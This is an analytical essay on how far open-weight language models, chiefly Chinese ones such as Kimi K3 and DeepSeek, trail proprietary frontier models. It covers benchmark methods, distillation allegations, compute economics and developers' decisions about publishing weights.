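In scaling01's analysis of Kimi K3, the forward-looking lag is much longer than the backward-looking one. When Moonshot AI announced the model in July 2026, scaling01 put it 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on the backward-looking measure. The forward-looking measure estimates when models will match Mythos Preview, which Anthropic launched under a restricted programme on 7 April 2026. A line fitted to the best Chinese models reaches Mythos Preview's estimated score on 7 March 2027, eleven months after that launch, with a 90% range of just under nine to just over fourteen months. A line fitted to Moonshot AI's own models reaches it in late December 2026. The true uncertainty is larger than the 90% range suggests, because scaling01 had to convert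 the target score from Anthropic's own version of the index and then treated it as exact.

Once an open model has closed a gap, the interval can be recorded as either a backward-looking or a forward-looking lag. OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 reached the same level about 4.3 months later. This lag is backward-looking if recorded under January 2025 and forward-looking if recorded under September 2024, though the forward-looking lag can only be known in hindsight. Recent averages of forward-looking lags are also biased, because they leave out gaps that no open model has closed yet, including those that will turn out longest.

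### How Epoch AI measures the lag

The most detailed public method comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI. It uses the *Epoch Capabilities Index*, or ECI, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The statistics come from *item response theory*, a method that examiners use for comparing people who sat different tests. The ECI gives each model a capability, C. Each benchmark has a difficulty, D, which is the capability a model needs to score 50%, and a slope, s, for how sharply scores rise as capability increases. In the usual form of such a model:

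**expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))**

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score one half. Epoch's software fits C, D and s to all the known scores at once. The models can be tested on different sets of benchmarks, as long as the sets overlap enough to connect the models. On the resulting scale, the original GPT-4 is at 126, GPT-5 at 150 and GPT-5.5 Pro, from April 2026, at 159.

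For the period from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch worked through the calendar a day at a time:

1. Take the open-weight model with the highest ECI available by that day.
2. Draw a new set of benchmark scores at random from the real set, so that some scores appear twice and others not at all, and calculate every model's ECI again. Repeat this many times. These are *bootstrap samples*, and they show how much the ranking depends on which test results happen to exist.
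3. Compare the open model with each past leader in every sample. If the open model comes out ahead in at least 5% of them, count it as having plausibly caught up with that leader.
4. Find the latest date on which the leader was a model that the open one had caught up with. The days since then are that day's lag.
5. Average the lags of all the days.

The average was four months. The score gap averaged 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11.

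The 5% criterion is generous to open models, because one that loses 95 comparisons out of 100 still counts as matching the leader. Epoch argues that such a difference isn't statistically significant. When it instead required the open model's score to be higher than the leader's, the average lag rose to six months.

The measured lag of Kimi K2.6, an open model released on 20 April 2026, depends heavily on this rule. Its ECI of 151.6 is above GPT-5's 150.0 but below the 153.5 of Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released on 18 November 2025. Under the strict rule, it was therefore at least 153 days behind at release. If it won just over 5% of its comparisons with every leader up to the end of January, but fewer against GPT-5.3 Codex, which OpenAI released on 5 February and which scores 155.9, its lag would be 74 days with the same scores.

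A lag of six months also fits the score gap better than four. Epoch compares the 8-point gap to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released 259 days (more than eight months) apart. Converting points to months this way is rough because frontier progress comes in jumps, but it puts four months towards the low end of what Epoch's own data support.

Epoch AI's earlier estimate, covering January 2023 to October 2025, gave an average lag of three months in the headline and 3.5 in the notes, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months and a score gap of 7 points. Epoch describes the newer gap as slightly larger, but the increase from three months to four does not prove that open models have fallen further behind. The newer figure lies well inside the older interval, and the two estimates used different procedures. In 2025 Epoch measured the distance between the open and proprietary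 curves at each level of capability rather than on each day. An average over almost three years, during which the gap sometimes closed completely, is also a poor baseline for a five-month average.

### Less familiar tests

The lag can also be measured without a single scale, by picking a score on a benchmark, such as 40%, and counting the months between the first proprietary model to pass it and the first open one. On 17 benchmarks with about 110 usable crossings, this method gave a lag in spring 2026 of roughly 4 to 6 months on the nine public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on the eight private ones, whose questions the testers don't publish. On both sets, the lag was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and has grown since. The two sets share no benchmarks, so their agreement is some evidence that the trend is real.

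The exact figures are less reliable. Developers reported some of the 2023 and 2024 scores themselves. For each score threshold, someone has to judge whether a model that was not tested on the benchmark would have reached it earlier. The first model to pass a threshold has also often had a lucky run, and since most testers try more proprietary models than open ones, luck probably makes the lag look longer than it is.

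The US government's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also found a long lag when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, in April 2026. CAISI (2026) put it about eight months behind the frontier, at the level of GPT-5. On DeepSeek's own test results it was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only two months old. Some of CAISI's scores, in per cent, show where the difference comes from:

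| Test | Tasks | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond, graduate science questions | public | 96 | 91 | 90 |
| SMT 2025, a mathematics contest | public | 99 | 94 | 96 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, repairing software | public | 81 | 79 | 74 |
| ARC-AGI-2, abstract puzzles | semi-private | 79 | 63 | 46 |
| PortBench, rewriting tools in another programming language | non-public | 78 | 60 | 44 |

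DeepSeek V4 Pro beats Opus 4.6 on the mathematics contest but trails it by 16 or 17 points on the two tests that developers cannot study freely. CAISI combined a wider set of 16 benchmarks into a rating where a 200-point lead means three times the odds of solving a given task. GPT-5.5 led DeepSeek V4 Pro by 460 points, which means about twelve times the odds.

The tests differ in difficulty as well as secrecy. All three models score 90% or more on the science questions and the contest, so those tests can't show which model is better. PortBench is harder, but CAISI built it and has not published it, so nobody outside can check it. CAISI also belongs to a government that regards China as its main rival in AI. Even so, other testers have found lags of similar length on unusual tasks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning from photographs of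 half-built IKEA furniture, and one of six to seven months in cyber capability.

Mozilla's estimate of 4.4 months is much closer to Epoch's general figure. It uses data from METR, a non-profit that rates a model by how long the tasks it can complete half the time would take a person. Mozilla fitted one trend to proprietary models and another to open ones. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind frontier US*, proprietary models could handle tasks of 8 to 12 hours, and open models reached the same length about four months later. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has described the report as partly advocacy, but Mozilla's estimate is no more favourable to open models than Epoch's.

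### Why the estimates differ

Developers can raise a model's score on a public benchmark by training it on similar problems or failing to remove the published questions from its training data. Epoch notes that open models tend to do worse than proprietary ones on private benchmarks, plausibly because developers of open models tune them harder to public benchmarks. It says its estimate of a four-month lag may therefore be too low.

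The mix of tests matters as much. Moonshot AI published results for Kimi K3 on 35 benchmarks. By scaling01's count, K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. But 24 of the 35 tested vision or *agentic* work, in which a model carries out a task over many steps with tools. None tested long documents or seriously tested mathematics. When Epoch tested K3 on FrontierMath, its own difficult mathematics benchmark, K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, a seven-month-old model. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* also reports that K3's performance in mathematics is well below its headline scores.

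K3's lag depends heavily on the index used. On the Intelligence Index, K3 fell between Opus 4.8, which was 49 days old when Moonshot AI announced K3, and Fable 5, which was 37 days old, so the lag was about a month and a half. On a preliminary ECI score, the lag was 4.4 to 5.3 months. According to scaling01, agentic tasks and short programming problems make up 58% of the Intelligence Index, so scaling01 treats it as a measure of everyday usefulness, not of general capability. The Intelligence Index may well be the better measure for a company choosing a coding assistant.

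Averaging a model's scores across a set of tests can also keep a casual reader from noticing that it does far worse on one test than on the rest, which is why Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, argues against the practice.

The blogger thezvi noted in *On Kimi K3* that all of Moonshot AI's scores for K3 came from its highest effort setting, which typically uses many more tokens than Fable or Sol used in similar tests. After allowing for this and for tuning, he estimated in July 2026 a lag of at least four months and probably six. This is one writer's judgement, made when few people had been able to try the model.

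Testing faults can also make open models look worse than they are. Testers with private questions often run Chinese models through independent hosting companies that promise to keep no data. Bugs in a host's software can make a model perform slightly worse than its developer intended, and they are hard to spot. Proprietary models avoid this problem because they run on their developers' own systems. Some of the extra lag on private benchmarks may therefore come from bad hosting, but nobody has measured how much.

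Excluding unreleased models, by contrast, makes the gap look smaller. Raschka and Epoch can count a proprietary model only when enough people can test it, and the leading companies sometimes hold back their best. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before its restricted launch, according to scaling01. Leaving such models out makes sense when comparing what customers can buy, but it understates the gap between what open and proprietary developers can build.

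### What people can run for themselves

Nearly all these figures compare the best open model with the best proprietary one, each on as much hardware as it needs. Kimi K3 needs a great deal. Even with most of its weights rounded to 4 bits, it takes up about 1.56 terabytes. Tom's Hardware reports that Mozilla's configuration for running it lists at least 64 AI chips. The makers of vLLM, a widely used program for running models, call for at least eight of Nvidia's GB300 chips, and several machines to serve many users. Mozilla described such a model as open but said most people who have it can't run it.

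People with less equipment have to choose a smaller model and accept a longer lag. Mozilla found that scores dropped ten points, to 52.6, when the model had to run on one server, and twenty-three points, to 40, when it had to run on one graphics chip. The best open model was then only three points behind the proprietary leader. For most people who run a model themselves, limited hardware therefore reduces capability more than choosing an open model does.

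The phrase "a single chip" can also be misleading. Inkling-Small, an open model from Thinking Machines, fits on one chip when compressed, but that chip is a B300 for data centres. The model needs at least 180 gigabytes of memory, far more than consumer cards have. In August 2025 Epoch estimated that models small enough for a consumer card trail the frontier by a year or less. That is long compared with 64 days, but still remarkably short for a model that runs on a home computer.

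### The record since Llama 3.1

In 2023 the best open models were well behind proprietary ones. On four benchmarks typical of the period, Cloutier and colleagues gave Meta's Llama 2 a combined score of 39.9 and GPT-3.5 Turbo 75.7, on a scale where the best result on each test counts as 100. The first open model to come close to the frontier on most later measures was Llama 3.1 405B, released on 23 July 2024. There are at least three defensible estimates of its lag.

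Raschka's tracker puts Llama's lag at 71 days. OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, exactly 71 days before Llama's release, and the two models score almost the same on Epoch's October 2025 scale, at 128.1 for Llama and 128.4 for GPT-4o. Epoch treated Llama as level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model at the time, because the difference between 128.1 and 130.0 was too small to be significant. By that rule, there was no lag until OpenAI released o1-mini in September.

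Meta took about 16 months to match the first GPT-4, which OpenAI released on 14 March 2023. This does not mean that Llama was 16 months behind the frontier when it appeared, because OpenAI had improved its models by then. Llama was also not the first open model to catch up with GPT-4. Epoch credits DeepSeek-V2 with doing so after about 14 months.

The table lists the main open releases since then for which analysts have published a lag. Raschka's figures use the Progress Index. The figures from *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) use version 4.1 of the Intelligence Index for models of all dates up to June 2026.

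| Weights published | Model | Raschka | yaroslavvb | Other measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | 71 days | – | level with the frontier (Epoch AI) |
| December 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 | – | 9.8 months | – |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | 130 days | – | – |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | – | 2.2 months | about 8 months (CAISI) |
| June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | – | 3.4 months | – |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 95 days | – | 4.4 to 5.3 months (scaling01) |
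| November 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days | – | – |

DeepSeek-R1 drew the most attention of these. When OpenAI's o1 appeared, it beat the best downloadable model, Phi-4, by 20 percentage points on graduate science questions and by 29 on hard mathematics problems, according to Epoch AI. Within weeks, R1 offered comparable reasoning to anyone who could run it. Its release led other Chinese companies to publish many open models, as Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models* (2025) recounts, and no open model published in the West that year matched the best of them.

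Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, showed the same pattern that CAISI later found in DeepSeek V4 Pro. It was the most capable Chinese model CAISI had tested at the time. It nearly matched GPT-5 on a broad test of knowledge, scoring 89.3% to GPT-5's 89.8%, and slightly beat it in one mathematics contest. On repairing software, it scored 56.2%, behind GPT-5 at 63.0% and the older Claude Opus 4 at 66.7%.

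By late April 2026 the best open models, Kimi K2.6 and Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro, were 6 points behind GPT-5.5 on the Intelligence Index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026). DeepSeek V4 Pro was 2 points below those two, but revised tests in version 4.1 of the index changed the order, giving DeepSeek V4 Pro a new record for open models.

### Which way the lag is moving

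Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* compared open and proprietary models on 18 measures. It found that open models' lag on a coding index had shrunk from 15 months to one or two, while their lag on most of the other measures had grown moderately. The average lag across all 18 stayed almost flat, at just under five months.

The Intelligence Index, which has a large share of coding and agentic tasks, also shows a falling lag, from 9.8 months for DeepSeek-V3 to between 2 and 3.5 months in the first half of 2026. The 9.8-month figure is doubtful, however, because version 4.1 of the index uses tests hard enough for today's models. Older models therefore score close together near the bottom, and yaroslavvb warns that their order is unreliable. The index places DeepSeek-V3 level with Claude 3 Opus, from early 2024. On Epoch's scale, DeepSeek-V3 is more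 than 5 points better than Claude 3 Opus, and the first frontier model to score higher than DeepSeek-V3 was o1-mini, released 105 days before it. If the starting lag was 105 days, or about 3.5 months, most of the improvement disappears.

On broad measures, the lag has been roughly steady. Raschka's release-day figures rose from 71 to 130, then fell to 95 and 64, so Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed by about as much as Llama 3.1 405B had more than two years earlier. Epoch's averages of three and four months are too uncertain to show a change. On private benchmarks, the lag has grown since January 2025, though poor hosting may account for part of the increase. Developers can influence these results least, so they are the best guide to how a model will handle work it wasn't trained for. The claim that open models are catching up is therefore well founded for coding, but not for general capability.

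Forecasts of whether and when open models will overtake proprietary ones depend on the measure as much as estimates of the lag do. If the trends that scaling01 fitted in July 2026 continue, the best Chinese models will overtake the best American ones on the Intelligence Index in late 2027, but never on the ECI. Mozilla's trends also point to a crossover, with task length doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for proprietary ones. At those rates, open models would close a 4.4-month lag in about eleven months. But scaling01 puts the doubling time for AI models at about four months. If that holds for proprietary models, the two groups are improving at almost the same rate, and closing the gap would take more than a decade.

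Doubleword's title predicted that an open model would be at the frontier on 3 December 2026. On that day, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 31 points behind Claude Fable 5.2 on Raschka's tracker.

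## Why open models stay close behind

A lag of a few months is short given how unequal the companies' resources are. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power (*compute*) in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, and OpenAI spent even more. Compute limits how large a model a company can train, how many experiments it can run and how many customers it can serve.

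### What keeps a lag steady

Developers improve their models by using more compute and by getting more out of each unit of it. Multiplying the amount by the efficiency gives *effective compute*. If capability depends mainly on effective compute, a simple formula gives the lag:

**lag in years = log R ÷ log G**

R is the leader's effective compute divided by the follower's, and G is the factor by which the leader's effective compute grows in a year. If G is ten, a follower with a tenth of the leader's effective compute is where the leader was a year ago. A follower with a third of it is just under six months behind, and one with half is a little over three and a half months behind.

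The lag stays the same as long as R and G do, even as everyone improves. To close it, followers have to gain effective compute faster than leaders. It grows if leaders gain faster, or if progress slows for everyone, because the same head start then takes more months to make up. Real developers also differ in data and skill, and a growth factor of ten is only an example, but the formula explains how a very large difference in resources can amount to a lag of a few months.

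A follower could catch up by inventing better methods, reproducing the leader's methods, or training on the outputs of the leader's models. Epoch AI judges each of these by whether it helps the follower more than the leader. For example, if a new technique doubles everyone's efficiency, R is still ten.

### Inventing better methods

Companies with little compute have a strong reason to use it efficiently. DeepSeek, for example, invented a way to compress what a model stores about the text it has already read. It also invented a form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same question, which avoids training a second model to judge them. Leading companies may be more cautious, because a failed experimental design wastes far more money in a very large training run.

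Kimi K3, released three months after Epoch AI's analysis, is a good example of what a follower can invent. According to Interconnects, Moonshot AI claims that changes to the architecture, data and training made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as Kimi K2 at turning compute into capability. K3 has 896 groups of weights called experts and uses only 16 of them for each token, so most of the model requires no computation at any given moment. Its new mechanism for handling long texts is closely related to one from late 2024 that academic researchers did much to develop.

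But Moonshot AI described this work publicly, so Anthropic and OpenAI can apply the same ideas with far more compute. They can also test more ideas of their own, since AI companies spend most of their compute on experiments rather than on the final training of a model. Some inventions, including the Transformer architecture behind modern language models, save more compute at larger scale. Higher salaries also favour the leaders. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, and between $100,000 and $200,000 at DeepSeek. It thinks that invention probably favours companies with more compute, and points out that reasoning models and the modern Transformer-based language model came from OpenAI and Google.

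Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, is more impressed by the followers. Chinese developers have raised orders of magnitude less money than American ones, yet when Moonshot AI released K3, he ranked it above the best models from Google and Meta. He suggests that Chinese developers can put a larger share of their compute into training because they have had fewer customers to serve. If so, the gap in training compute is smaller than the gap in total compute. This advantage shrinks as a model becomes popular. Within days of launching K3, Moonshot had to stop accepting new subscribers because it was short of capacity.

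### Reproducing ideas

OpenAI's o1-preview showed in September 2024 that a model could solve much harder problems by working through a long chain of reasoning before answering. OpenAI said it had used reinforcement learning, but kept the details and the model's full reasoning private. DeepSeek found its own method, in which a model attempted problems whose answers software could check, and training strengthened whatever had led to correct answers. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train, and o1 perhaps 4 × 10²⁵, though it calls the o1 figure speculative.

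If both estimates are right, DeepSeek matched o1-preview in about four months with a tenth of the compute. Many people at the time believed the saving was much larger. As thezvi explains, they compared only the computing cost of training DeepSeek-V3, about six million dollars, with the entire budgets of American laboratories.

Just knowing that something can work helps a company decide where to concentrate its effort. Within seven months, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, from only a rough description of its design. Their version scored 80.3% on a measure of accuracy, compared with AlphaFold 2's 90.2%, and took about half the compute. Lambert thinks Chinese developers are efficient partly because they concentrate on catching up, which costs less than finding the next big step.

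Leading companies can copy too, perhaps faster. Epoch AI repeats a rumour that Anthropic reproduced reasoning models within about two weeks of o1's announcement. Researchers move in both directions between the leading companies and those behind them, and anyone can study a method that DeepSeek or Moonshot AI publishes. MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use much more compute for experiments than for final training, so copying has not removed their need to do research.

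Copying also takes time. If a new training run takes three months, a developer that understood a leader's method on the day of release would still finish three months later. Raschka's release-day lags of 64 to 130 days are similar in length.

### What distillation can transfer

Distillation best meets Epoch AI's test because a company can improve a weaker model a lot by training it on a stronger model's answers, while the stronger model's owner has much less to gain from the weaker model's answers.

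DeepSeek demonstrated how well it works with its own models. It had R1 produce about 800,000 examples, around 4 billion tokens in total, and fine-tuned several of Alibaba's much smaller Qwen2.5 models on them. Epoch AI gives these scores, in per cent:

| Model | Active parameters | AIME, a mathematics contest | MATH, competition problems | GPQA Diamond, graduate science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
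| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Distilled Qwen | 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

The 32-billion-parameter Qwen keeps most of R1's ability with about a twentieth of its 671 billion total parameters. The smallest model still does well on MATH but poorly on AIME. On GPQA, which has four options per question, it scores not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

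The reduction in compute varies just as much. Compared with ordinary training, distillation cut the pre-training compute needed to reach a given score by a factor of several on GPQA and by a factor of hundreds or more on MATH. A developer who looked only at MATH would expect distillation to easily make up for a tenfold compute disadvantage.

There is less evidence about broader ability. The open-source model Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training, so Epoch AI treats sixfold as an upper limit on the gain from distillation. In direct comparisons, human voters preferred OpenAI's GPT-5 to the smaller GPT-5-mini about 56% of the time. From such cases, Epoch AI guesses that distillation shrinks a tenfold disadvantage severalfold but doesn't eliminate it. In the earlier example,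 reducing the disadvantage from tenfold to threefold would shorten the lag from a year to just under six months.

Distilled models may also do better on popular benchmarks than in general use, and OpenAI's small models often do worse on tasks that need a lot of factual knowledge. Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, expects distillation to matter less as reinforcement learning becomes more important, because a model learns more from its own attempts and less from a teacher's answers. But a stronger model can also help with reinforcement learning by writing practice problems or grading attempts.

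### The accusations against Chinese developers

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) alleges that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies allegedly went through resellers. One reseller allegedly ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the companies' requests with those of ordinary customers.

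According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against criteria and write out the step-by-step reasoning behind finished answers. Moonshot AI concentrated on coding, tool use and computer vision. MiniMax was still collecting data when Anthropic released a new model, and moved nearly half its requests to that model within 24 hours.

Anthropic said it had identified the companies from internet addresses, shared infrastructure and details attached to the requests. Some of these details matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot AI staff. Anthropic didn't publish the records, so outsiders can't check the evidence. It also has an interest in the accusation, since it competes with the three companies and cites their conduct as a reason for export controls on chips. None of the three had replied publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.

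In June, Anthropic wrote that operators linked to Alibaba had run the largest distillation campaign it knew of. Chen and Zhang (2026) reported in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, that Alibaba had not answered their questions. They quoted Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called distillation a common technique and accused Anthropic of trying to hold China back. In September, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation in an advisory, and Anthropic published new figures, which EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) summarises.

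The table combines Anthropic's two sets of figures. Its last column is based on Lambert's guess of 10,000 tokens per exchange, which Epoch AI also uses.

| Company | Period | Exchanges alleged | Tokens at 10,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | up to February 2026 | 150,000 | 1.5 billion |
| Moonshot AI | up to February 2026 | 3.4 million | 34 billion |
| MiniMax | up to February 2026 | 13 million | 130 billion |
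| Xiaomi | 20 days, March and April | 400,000 | 4 billion |
| Zhipu AI | 17 days, June and July | 3.4 million | 34 billion |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 121 billion |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | 23 million | 230 billion |
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.5 trillion |

DeepSeek needed only about 4 billion tokens to distil R1 into Qwen, and most of these totals are far larger. The totals probably overstate the amount of useful training data, because each exchange in a long coding task can repeat much of the one before. They also measure how much data the companies allegedly collected, and don't show how much that data improved their models.

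Distillation is also widespread outside these alleged campaigns. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1 and turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages for a Qwen model. The researchers warned that relying too heavily on distillation could leave developers dependent on others' breakthroughs. Distillation is not illegal, though it can break OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of use.

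### How much distillation explains about Kimi K3

The dispute became diplomatic after Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, wrote that the government had information that the company had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop K3 (NDTV, *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI*). Some researchers objected that there was no evidence for the claim (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). China's commerce ministry made the same objection and added that many American companies distil Chinese models (translated in CSET, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*). OpenAI later made its own accusation against Moonshot AI (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

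A pseudonymous commentator quoted by NDTV argued that the dates did not fit, because Moonshot AI was already testing K3 internally in April or May. Fable 5 had been public for only 37 days when Moonshot AI announced K3 in July. The timing is a good argument against Fable having shaped K3's pre-training, but a weaker one for the later stages of training, which can use new data quickly, as MiniMax's alleged switch within 24 hours illustrates.

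Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of its answers, according to the Russian news report *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* in The Insider. A model trained on Claude's outputs might well do this, but so might one whose training data included many of the Claude conversations people have posted online.

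K3's abilities are also uneven. When British and American government institutes tested it on exploiting flaws in the Chrome browser, it scored 32.2% and the leading American models scored 76.2%, a much wider gap than on general benchmarks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation could be the reason. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for offensive hacking, so training data collected from Claude's answers would contain plenty of ordinary programming but very little offensive hacking.

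The explanation fits, but others do too. Moonshot AI may have left hacking tasks out of its training data, or K3 may be weaker at difficult reasoning in general. One security tester quoted by thezvi had seen the same weakness in every open-weight model and thought weak reasoning was the more likely cause.

Lambert thinks covert distillation contributed at most "to a relatively small degree", since K3's architecture and training show that Moonshot AI is solving the same problems as OpenAI and Anthropic. Thezvi agrees that distillation was far from the only cause but thinks it clearly contributed. He notes that K3 is a very large model whose preliminary score on Epoch's index is exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models, so its strength needs no special explanation. He also cites Greenblatt's estimate that K3's pre-training is about eight months behind the leaders. Thezvi believes its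 later training is closer to theirs, partly because of distillation.

That account seems the most plausible, because answers collected from Claude would mainly affect the later training. It also makes Lambert's view easier to reconcile with his critics', since most of the work in K3 could be Moonshot AI's own even if distillation shortened the lag by some months. An American official told Reuters that the US government considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Neither side has published a comparison of the same model trained with and without such data.

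New safeguards at Anthropic may provide better evidence. In October 2026 the company said the safeguards had cut the data distillers could collect by 90% to 99%, EconoTimes reports. If other American developers achieve the same, and distillation is the main reason Chinese models have stayed close, those trained from now on should fall further behind.

### Why cheaper training does not close the gap

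In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) distinguish two consequences of cheaper training. The *access effect* is that more developers can afford to reach a given level of capability. The *performance effect* is that every developer gets a better model for the same spending.

Suppose that a model able to pass a certain law exam takes 100 units of compute to train, and that three developers have 10, 50 and 1,000 units. Only the largest can train it. If efficiency improves tenfold, the same model takes 10 units and all three can train it. The largest developer still has 100 times the effective compute of the smallest, however, and can now train a model that would previously have taken 10,000 units, so it may be the first to reach new abilities.

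When a free model can do what only the best proprietary model could do a year earlier, that capability has spread. People often treat this access effect as proof that the leaders are losing their position, but whether a leader is still ahead depends on what it can do when the free model appears.

The leader's extra compute stops mattering only on tasks where models are close to the maximum score. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen was three points behind R1 on MATH, where neither could score much higher, but more than nine behind on graduate science questions. On harder tasks, followers still trail by the same ratio after efficiency gains that everyone shares.

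### What could widen the lag

Epoch AI tentatively guesses that the lag has been fairly steady because the gap in compute has been too. The gap in training compute alone has grown somewhat, and it could soon grow faster. American companies are building data centres that will each cost tens of billions of dollars and hold millions of chips. Chinese developers have less money for this, and export controls limit the chips they can buy. Reuters reports that Washington announced further restrictions on 16 November 2026. Tang Jie of Zhipu AI has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may actually be widening.

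However, Kratsios alleged that Moonshot AI had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips, which the controls cover, and had used more of them in Thailand. If he is right, K3 owes less to efficiency than its admirers believe, and the controls have been weaker in practice than on paper. Epoch AI thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much for two or three years, but is less sure about the years after that, when China may make more advanced chips of its own.

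Leading developers can also keep their best models private or offer them only to selected customers, which prevents competitors from distilling them. Trackers that leave out these unreleased models would understate how far open models are behind.

AI could also speed up AI research. A leader can run more copies of a better model to write code and carry out experiments, so its efficiency might improve faster than a follower's even if the difference in compute stayed the same. In April 2026 Epoch AI called these gains noticeable at most but expected them to become important within a few years. Followers can rent many of the same models, so a leader's advantage depends largely on how much better its private models are.

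### Who chooses to publish

The factors above affect how good a model a follower can build. Open-weight models also depend on developers being willing to release the weights, and several developers have changed their minds about doing so.

In his July 2024 essay *Open Source AI is the Path Forward*, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that open models protect privacy, that wide scrutiny makes them safer and that outside developers would help improve Meta's own models. Meta also had little to lose, since it earned its money from advertising, not from selling access to models. Less than two years later, it released Muse Spark as a proprietary model. Shortly before that, it had reportedly planned to offer open versions of its new generation of models "eventually".

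In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss, its first open language model since GPT-2 in 2019, but it sells access to its strongest models. A company can gain users this way without giving away its main product. Lambert suggests that gpt-oss may have succeeded partly because businesses want a cheap model for repetitive work with software tools.

Chinese companies have had different reasons. Lambert, who has visited several of them, believes that most want to build the best model possible, much as OpenAI and Anthropic do, and began publishing weights because they needed users, attention and feedback, especially from Silicon Valley. Dean Ball, a former White House official who now works at OpenAI, thinks the motive is partly ideological, but also that companies like Moonshot AI know few people would pay for a Chinese model that is behind the frontier. Both explanations suggest that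 a developer has less reason to publish once its models are good enough to sell.

After DeepSeek-R1's success, Baidu, which had been committed to proprietary models, published the weights of ERNIE 4.5 and cited DeepSeek as a reason. In July 2026 Xi Jinping endorsed open-source AI in a speech at the World AI Conference. Ball thinks the Chinese government tolerates open releases mostly because it underestimates what AI may become, and partly because a shortage of chips makes it hard for Chinese companies to serve foreign customers themselves. Thezvi expects the government to drop the policy abruptly if it comes to see the models as dangerous.

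Alibaba has published most of its Qwen models since 2024 but kept the strongest for its own cloud service. In July 2026, days after K3 appeared, it announced that Qwen 3.8, with 2.4 trillion parameters, would have open weights. Thezvi guesses that Alibaba's proprietary models weren't good enough to compete with the American ones. In November, Alibaba returned to a proprietary release with Qwen4-Max.

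If Moonshot AI also kept its next model closed, Kimi K3.1 Pro would remain the best open model until another developer published a better one. Open models would keep falling further behind closed ones, even if Chinese developers were improving their models as fast as before.

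## Whether open models erode commercial advantage

The most advanced models cost so much to train that their developers need customers who will pay well for them. The 2023 Google memo predicted that such customers would disappear, because people would not pay for a restricted model when a free one was about as good. That prediction can now be tested against later sales figures.

### Four kinds of moat

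For language models, the word "moat" covers four advantages, and a company can lose one of them and keep the others.

| Advantage | What it means | What would show it eroding |
|---|---|---|
| A better model | The model does things that no competing model can do | Open models match new proprietary ones sooner, on tasks that customers care about |
| A lower cost of serving | The company can run a model of a given quality more cheaply than others can | Independent hosts produce equally good answers at a lower cost |
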